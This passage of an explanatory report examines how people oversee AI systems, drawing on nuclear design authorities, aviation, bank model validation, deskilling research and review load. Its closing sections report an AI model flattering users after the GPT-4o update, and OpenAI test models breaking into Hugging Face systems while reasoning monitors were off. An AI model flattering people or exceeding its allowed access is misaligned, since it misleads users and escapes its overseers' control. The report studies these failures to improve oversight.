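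### The nuclear industry's answer

Masad could change Replit's product because his company still had the people who built it. A nuclear power station may run for longer than its designers stay in business, and its owner will alter it many times. *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), a report from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addresses this problem by setting out what designers, plant operators (the companies that run the stations) and regulators should each be responsible for.

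Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has turned the idea into detailed guidance for its inspectors. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) uses three terms for the knowledge that a licensee, the company licensed to run a nuclear site, must have or be able to call on:

- The *design authority* is a function inside the licensee. It is responsible for keeping the design sound over the plant's whole life, and it holds the knowledge to do so.
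- A *responsible designer* is an organisation, often the plant's original designer, with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of the systems that matter for safety.
- An *intelligent customer* knows enough to understand a responsible designer's work and what it means for the rest of the plant. The design authority has to be one.

The design authority has the final say on proposed design changes. It is independent of operations staff, who might be tempted to approve a change that keeps the plant running, and its head has a reporting line to the board. It also assesses changes in how staff run the plant, even if the equipment stays the same. If it thinks the staff are compromising safety, it can formally recommend that they stop. Operations staff normally still own the safety case, so they remain responsible for safety.

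A design authority has to retain its knowledge when staff change. ONR expects licensees to write down what key individuals know informally and to have successors ready for posts that only one person can currently fill. Records must match the plant as it is now. When a supplier delivers a part that departs from the specification, the design authority must normally assess the difference before anyone accepts the part.

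A licensee can hire a responsible designer, but it cannot hand over its overall responsibility for the design. Their contract should let the licensee inspect the designer's competence. It should also prevent the designer from arranging changes with plant staff without the design authority's knowledge. The licensee also needs a plan in case the designer goes bankrupt or another company buys it.

A companion guide, ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023), describes how to control design changes. After a "design freeze", anyone who wants to alter the design must justify the change and assess its effects. One person does the work, a second checks it and a third approves it. ONR prefers the checker to use a different method, since someone who only repeats the arithmetic may miss a mistaken approach. It also warns that adding layers of approval can make each person feel less responsible.

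The same guide calls for reviews of whether the whole design still meets its original intent, because many small departures can add up. They can add up in language models too. A company may edit a chatbot's instructions forty times in a year, and each edit may look harmless to the person who approves it.

### When a company cannot hold the knowledge

Not every company can do this. A utility with a single reactor from a foreign vendor may not own the design and would struggle to keep specialists in every system. ONR allows the vendor to own the design and outside firms to hold the detailed knowledge, but the licensee still has to show how it will acquire enough knowledge of its own. Long-term contractors who work inside the company can count towards this knowledge.

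One central body, under contract to the Ministry of Defence, is the design authority for British submarine reactors at several sites, and each licensee must "co-operate intelligently" with it. Companies that run civil reactors share experience through owners' groups for particular reactor types. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, explored such cooperation between vendors and owners in *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* (2015).

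Hospitals that use the same sepsis alarm could similarly share a team. It could test each new version for twenty hospitals, question the vendor with more bargaining power than any one hospital has, and warn all twenty when one finds a fault. But the team would know the alarm better than it knew each hospital. Epic's second sepsis model needed a much higher threshold at Emory than in Michigan, so a single recommended threshold would have worked badly for at least one of them. Each hospital would still need someone who knows its laboratory and wards and can tell which of the team's advice applies there.

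### A design authority for a purchased AI system

ONR lists the minimum knowledge a design authority needs, starting with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is". The table adapts that list to the hospital's sepsis alarm.

| For a nuclear plant | For a purchased sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the design | Why the builder chose this target and this definition of sepsis, and which alternatives it rejected |
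| Research behind it | Outside tests of the model, and a description of the patients it learned from |
| Requirements | The architect's purpose, tolerable errors, and each input with its name and unit |
| Limits | Threshold, patients for whom the score is unreliable, and the fault at which staff must switch it off |
| Calculations, and the ability to repeat them | Saved local cases and the means to rerun them; retraining stays with the vendor |
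| Checks on the design | The vendor's tests, with the pass marks it set in advance |
| Assumptions | For example, that nurses enter vital signs soon after taking them |
| Operating experience | Overrides, missed cases, outages and reports from other hospitals |

Most of this would fit in a file that a few people keep up to date. In England, the paired safety cases that NHS standards require already contain some of it. The file is useful only if those people also have authority over changes. If the laboratory had to ask them before renaming the lactate test, they would find lactate on the file's list of inputs, and the technician could add the new code before the old one disappeared. They would also decide whether to accept a vendor's update and whether the hospital may use the scores for a new purpose, such as allocating intensive-care beds.

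In a small hospital, the group might be a sepsis doctor and an IT specialist who spend a few hours a month on the sepsis alarm. A named contact at the vendor would be the responsible designer. The group should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the alarm. Two people would be excessive for a program that sorts meeting requests. ONR also gives larger hazards more attention.

The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. An engineer can usually explain why a pipe has a certain thickness, but the people who trained a large language model often cannot trace a particular answer to a design decision. The design authority can explain the choices people made about data, instructions and permissions, but has to rely on tests for the rest. The supplier of an online model can also replace it overnight from another country, which a reactor vendor cannot do. The hospital can use its authority to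 reject an update only if the contract lets it keep the old version long enough to test the new one.

### Aviation's separate approvals

Aviation regulators spread responsibility over several organisations and approve each one for its part, whereas nuclear regulators concentrate design knowledge in one function. European Union rules set separate approvals for designing, producing and maintaining aircraft, and an airline needs its own certificate to fly passengers. Another approval covers managing continuing airworthiness, which means keeping track of each aircraft's condition, inspections and modifications. One company may hold several of these approvals.

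The rules also require the holders to communicate with each other. The designer must supply maintenance instructions and investigate reports of failures, and the organisations that maintain and manage aircraft must report serious defects to the designer. Mechanics work from approved data, so they cannot devise their own modifications. If a type of aircraft is found to be unsafe, the authority can order every airline that flies it to correct the problem. Aircraft technicians therefore have a title, a licence and someone to contact about problems, while most AI frameworks do not name the technician's role.

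Even so, people can still lack the knowledge they need. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI. It used one sensor at a time, and that day the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees.

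The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT (2019), traces how several parties each held part of the picture.

| Party | What it had | What went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Full knowledge of MCAS and its reliance on one sensor | Left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and assumed that crews would quickly recognise and counter a fault |
| Repair shop in the US | The sensor, on its bench | Did not detect the miscalibration |
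| Maintenance engineers | The aircraft and its fault log | Left no reliable proof that they had tested the sensor properly after fitting it |
| Crew of the previous flight | A remedy: they switched off the electric motor that MCAS used | Did not record this, or the continuous stall warning, in the log |
| Crew of flight 610 | The aircraft's actual behaviour | Had no description of MCAS and no written account of the remedy |

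The alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display. The engineers in Jakarta therefore addressed the faults in the log, which concerned speed and altitude readings. Their repairs were reasonable for those entries but left the bad sensor in place.

The KNKT found nine contributing factors without singling one out as the cause, so its report cannot show that a fuller log entry would have saved the flight. Informing operators is one step in the technician's loop, but it does not replace correcting the design. After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how to respond to the fault, but MCAS stayed the same. In March 2019 it activated on another false reading, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

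### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long used a different safeguard, which is to have someone other than the builder test a model before its first use and again afterwards. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the main US text on this for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered quantitative models, such as those a bank might use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default.

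Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on the launch, lacks competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The same test would suit the hospital's design authority.

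Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model generally neither built nor used it and had no stake in the result. Builders and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Validation had three main parts. For a model of loan defaults, they would look like this:

- *Conceptual soundness:* is there good evidence for the method and for each variable in it?
- *Ongoing monitoring:* has the bank started lending to a kind of customer the model has never seen?
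- *Outcomes analysis:* if the model predicted that 2% of a group would default, how many did?

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosens much of the rest.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
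| Who validates | Generally staff with no part in building or using the model | People with expertise and enough independence; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Purchased models | Validated like the bank's own | Still validated, though the vendor may withhold code and data |
| Main audience | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
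| Generative AI and agents | Not yet an issue | Excluded |

Supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The looser text may spare small banks pointless annual paperwork. But fixed review dates gave validators a reason to check models that nobody was worried about, and slow drift often causes no worry until late.

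The agencies left out generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", which is also a reason to check them often. The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including one each on performance monitoring, testing and vendor risk, and another on internal audit and independent challenge. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may also consider how a bank flags changes and "scope drift", when a system starts to do more than the bank approved.

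Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that validating a system once may not be enough if it gives different answers to the same question, or if its behaviour changes when someone updates the model or edits its instructions. This problem was less common under SR 11-7. Steptoe adds that an agent can become riskier with no change to the model, for example when a bank lets it make payments as well as draft letters. In the Replit case, too, the agent's access to live data mattered more than which model it ran on.

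Banks do not have to follow this framework either, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the OCC expects to keep updating it. Examiners can still ask hard questions under their existing powers. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that by October US regulators were asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents and how they would shut them down. The agencies declined to comment.

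For a purchased system, much now depends on the contract. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli warns that a vendor can switch the underlying model under an agreement that predates the new model. The firm advises banks to negotiate audit rights and notice of material changes. With notice, a bank knows when to test again, but it still needs a validator with the skill to run the test and the authority to keep the new model out of service if it fails.

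## Keeping operators competent

A bank that hires a skilled validator, or a hospital that puts an experienced nurse in charge of its sepsis alarm, cannot assume that the skill will last. People keep a skill by using it, and they use it less when a system does most of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

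1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, including the cases that designers found too hard or did not foresee.
2. Most of the time she only has to watch. Hardly anyone can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so designers add alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.
3. When something goes wrong, she has to take over. She is out of practice by then, and an abnormal situation takes more skill than a normal one.
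4. She also has to work out what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for this. In an emergency there is no time.
5. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually. Their successors never will.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A manager is likely to budget less for training when a system is more reliable.

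Nurses who use the sepsis alarm would lose skill gradually. A nurse without an alarm decides for herself which patients may have sepsis, and later learns from the laboratory results whether she was right. With an alarm, she mostly examines the patients it flags. After a few years she may have examined just as many septic patients but picked out far fewer of them herself.

Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. People who oversee AI systems depend mostly on thinking skills like these.

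### Losing a skill: endoscopists after AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied what doctors who were used to this software found without it.

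Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its arrival with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of those after.

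The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and they found eight cancers, compared with six before.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes, other trends or a different mix of patients could still explain it.

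The doctors also seem to have been busier in the second period. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI. That is a 74% increase, even though the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Doctors in a hurry might miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

A longer study found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, and the weaker ones did not change. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also mentions a prospective trial that found no change,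 and calls the evidence inconsistent.

Experienced doctors may lose some skill within months, but nobody has shown that they usually do. The studies tested how well doctors work without the software, which is Bainbridge's third step, but not whether they notice when it misses something while it is on. A doctor who has lost some skill may also still find more with AI than a fully skilled doctor finds without it, since Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points.

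### Never acquiring it: developers and a new library

Unlike the endoscopists, who already had a skill they could lose, someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never develop one. Bainbridge had the same fear about the second generation of plant operators. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with software developers. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, though the assistant in the trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

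The trial randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without the assistant. All knew the Python language, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15%, though the paper reports it as 17%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find errors in code, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned.

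AI did not make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. What people asked the AI for seems to have mattered a good deal.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
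| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking about concepts causes learning. Perhaps curious developers both ask more questions and score better. Still, the developers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything.

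More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial shows what can happen when experienced people learn something new, but it doesn't show what happens to a beginner over a career. Participants were also told to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and they took the quiz right afterward. A developer who expects to maintain the code for years may have more reason to understand it.

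Other research suggests the same but is also short-term or observational. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when help was easy to get, and those who were learning less may also have asked for more of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while usage data cover millions of people but show them using skills they already have.

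A rusty expert can probably recover with practice, but someone who never learned needs to be taught. Rousse and Scapini (2026) worry in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people used to develop the judgment needed to supervise it. An employer may not notice the missing skills for years, because its senior staff learned before AI arrived.

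### Approval fatigue and review load

An operator who has kept her skills may not have time to use them, because AI agents can produce more requests and output than one person can check.

Approval fatigue arises partly because operators must read many requests to catch a few dangerous ones. Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At 20 seconds each, reading the requests takes more than an hour a day, and she will see a dangerous one about once a week. She will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can affect the agent. If the people who train it treat approval as a sign of success, they may train it to produce plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

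*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review load in detail, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

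The company reached the goal after ten months, and AI use seems to account for much of the gain. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

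These percentages, combined with the growth in volume, show roughly where the extra work went for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were doing more careful reviews than before, but the number of those reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the amount of code grew with the use of AI. Changes approved without comment or not reviewed at all made up most of the difference.

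Several measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author. They drew about 9% more human comments, but took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The paper calls the acceptance rate for pull requests "essentially flat", though a footnote reports a fall from 91% to 85%.

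He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly. Their measures would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending, so other companies may do less well.

Open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 collections of AI-related code and found that humans reviewed changes with signs of AI use less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved human-and-AI changes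 fastest when the contributors had little ownership of the code. These changes may need review the most, although some could be trivial.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 25% used AI to choose which parts of a code change deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This could help reviewers use limited time well, but a reviewer who reads only the parts the AI flags will miss any problems in the rest.

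### Practice without the system

The most obvious remedy is to have people regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that employers should require it rather than leave it to individuals.

Practicing without AI on real cases can cause harm. In colonoscopy, if AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, doctors working without it would find an adenoma in about 81 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are very small, so the harm is less than this suggests, but the practice is still hard to justify to a patient who could have had the software on.

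The Polish study also happens to test this remedy. After the endoscopists began using AI, they still did 47% of their examinations without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent the loss. Perhaps the practice lacked feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Or perhaps the rate fell for another reason and the practice was preserving their skill.

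Practice on old cases with known answers avoids both problems, because no patient goes without treatment and the doctor learns at once what she missed. The hospital pays for her time and for someone to choose the cases. Bainbridge recommended simulators for similar reasons, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of.

Someone also has to make sure that operators don't use AI while they practice. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

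Rotation is a milder version, in which people move between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work. A nurse who checks the model's replies for two hours and then returns to the ward gets a rest from the screen and keeps examining patients. However, rotation adds handovers, at which information can get lost. Mitchell and colleagues only propose rotation, so how often people should rotate is a guess.

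### Pauses and planted errors

A planned pause makes the operator do something before she can approve an action. She might write down her own view before seeing the AI's, or name the evidence for an action before the agent may carry it out. Short experiments support asking people for their own answer first, at least when they know enough to have one. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. A pause on every request would also bring back approval fatigue. It makes more sense to reserve pauses for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, and to let the agent do harmless things without asking.

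A pause that only makes people wait, such as a 30-second countdown, may achieve little because they might spend it checking their email. The programmers who caught hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had taken longer, but they chose to spend that time and presumably used it to look for problems.

Planted errors test whether operators are still paying attention. Airports have used this method for years. The X-ray machine inserts an image of a gun or knife into the scan of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then displays a message that it was a test.

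The reason for doing this is that people miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments by the same group, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses, mostly by making people more willing to report a target. That also produces more false alarms. Under the signal-detection condition for a useful check, these can cancel the benefit when real errors are rare.

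A hospital could plant two errors a night among the 200 replies its nurse reads, for a total of 60 over 30 nights. If she caught 48 of them, or 80%, her true detection rate would probably be between 70% and 90%. So the test can detect a serious lapse within a month but not a small decline. The hospital also has to count how many correct replies she rejects and make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

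The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, or the nurse will learn to spot the fakes. Someone therefore has to write new ones whenever the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining, but warn that employers could instead use the monitoring to judge staff. A nurse who fears for her job may start rejecting anything doubtful.

### Certificates, time and the right to refuse

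Certification makes competence a condition of doing the job. Operators of US nuclear reactors, for example, must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years to keep their licences. The AI Act's requirement on AI literacy doesn't specify a level that staff must reach, so an employer would have to write its own test for most AI systems.

That test should take place without AI, because assisted work can hide what a person doesn't know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces, argues that two programmers can produce the same code with AI even when only one has learned much from it. Its results are consistent with the idea that AI-free qualifying contests let through people who used AI to support their practice and stop those who used it to avoid practising. The study is observational and covers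 elite competitors, so it gives only modest support for testing nurses this way.

Examinations require money and staff time, and a hospital with few nurses may be reluctant to fail any. A certificate also does not reflect the conditions of a particular shift; for example, a nurse who passed in March may have 400 replies to read one night in November.

She therefore needs protected time and the authority to refuse. At the company He and colleagues studied, commenting on 39% of pull requests at the new volume would have taken about 121 reviews with written comments for every 100 pull requests it used to handle, nearly twice the 65 it got. The company could have paid for more reviewers, accepted less code, or openly decided which changes to merge without human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets.

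Giving operators authority to refuse also reduces output, and that authority may exist only on paper. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the people who approve AI output from those who benefit when it goes through, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. No trial has compared such arrangements for AI overseers, though the reasoning is the same as for independent validators in banks. A record of people using the authority is one useful sign that it is real. If a hospital's nurses haven't stopped a system in three years, either it has worked remarkably well or the nurses don't believe they are allowed to stop it.

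### An expert beside the operator

All of these remedies are meant to keep one person competent at everything. An alternative is to give her a colleague who knows what she doesn't.

The US nuclear industry did this after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument led them to believe that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. They had largely followed their training, which had not prepared them for this combination of readings.

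The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a degree-level education in engineering or science and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. The advisor assessed what was happening and advised the shift supervisor but did not operate the controls, which left time to consider whether the operators were following the right procedure.

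Round-the-clock cover is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs at least five people working 40 hours each. The Commission saw the role as a stopgap until supervisors had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays. In 1985 it allowed plants to have a senior operator with the right education fill the post as well. This saves money, but the person meant to step back and think may also be directing the response. Plants changed their training, procedures and control rooms in the same years, so no one can tell from their later safety record how much the advisors contributed.

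A hospital could have one sepsis specialist and one data scientist on call for several wards, since it could not put both beside every nurse. It would need a clear rule about when nurses should contact them. Nurses would still have to recognise that something was odd, but that is easier than identifying the problem.

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed parts of the account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. If that is right, the outages are poor evidence that AI-written code is dangerous, though review by a second engineer might still have helped.

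A shift technical advisor mostly waits for something unusual, whereas a senior engineer under the reported rule would have to look at every AI-assisted change from a less experienced colleague. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written by the end of the study, so a rule like Amazon's would have covered nearly everything its junior developers wrote. The senior staff were already reviewing twice as much as before, and many of their sign-offs would probably have become silent approvals.

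Sign-off also depends on a supply of senior engineers, who learned by writing and fixing code. Junior engineers who submit AI-written changes for approval may not learn enough to replace them. A company could ask junior engineers to explain, without AI, what each change does and how it might fail before a senior engineer reviews it. Each change would take longer, and nobody seems to have tested whether this works, but the senior engineer would at least find out which juniors understand the code they submit.

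## Who oversees AI systems inside the companies that build them

Companies that build AI models have the same trouble reviewing code, and some of that code goes into their next models. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that human review has become the bottleneck there.

A company that builds AI systems also fills all four roles itself. Anthropic decides what Claude is for, trains it, updates it and uses it in its own research, and one researcher may take part in all four. Like the doctor who wrote her own program for sorting referrals, she may have no colleague in a position to catch what she misses. The doctor's mistakes affect only her own practice, but a mistake in a model can affect every customer, and perhaps the models it helps to build.

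In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It also reported having about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The number of agents is harder to interpret because an agent may be doing anything from designing an experiment to renaming files.

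Outsiders have examined one of the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed that argument. Six months later Claude was leading a far larger share of the research, so a review of the February models could no longer establish whether the risk was low.

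### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

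OpenAI had run automated tests, safety tests and a small user trial, and experienced model designers had spent time talking to the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the designers said the model felt slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery.

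The company then went ahead with the release because the numbers were good, despite some testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers were only advisers and could not block a release.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, and a company that stopped every launch over such objections might release very little. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight these doubts deserved.

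The failure came partly from how OpenAI had defined success. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings could reward flattery during training, and the user trial could reward it again. Tests of the hospital software against cost data had a similar weakness.

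OpenAI's expert testers knew how the company wanted its models to behave, but a psychiatric nurse might have asked what constant agreement does to someone in a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so even a rare harm could affect many people.

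OpenAI promised several changes to its approval process:

- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, weighing testers' impressions as well as measurements.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch even when the user trial goes well.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy, and some updates go first to volunteers.
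- The company announces small updates too, with their known limitations.

The last change matters to ChatGPT users. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it, so users who noticed a difference had little information to explain it. But in its account, OpenAI does not name the person who approves a model's behaviour or give testers a veto. A tester with the same doubts today would have a better argument but not necessarily more power to block an update.

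### Who was responsible for the July 2026 tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained access without permission to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The important questions for the division of roles are who set up the tests, who was watching, who could stop them and who had to tell Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran the tests itself to measure how well its models could attack software. The company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not given the tested models all the safeguards that its customers' models have. It also had not switched on the monitors that read the models' written reasoning, though it was already using them on many training runs. Its staff still received several warnings. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

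| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Looked into an alert about suspicious activity and decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Security team | Began repairing the affected service; the evaluations later resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that someone had broken into its systems |
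| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated a new alert and began stopping evaluation runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Traced the break-in to its own agents, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

The leaders who handled the July repair did not fully understand what the internal team had seen in May. The same problem arose with the renamed lactate test, but here it arose within a single company.

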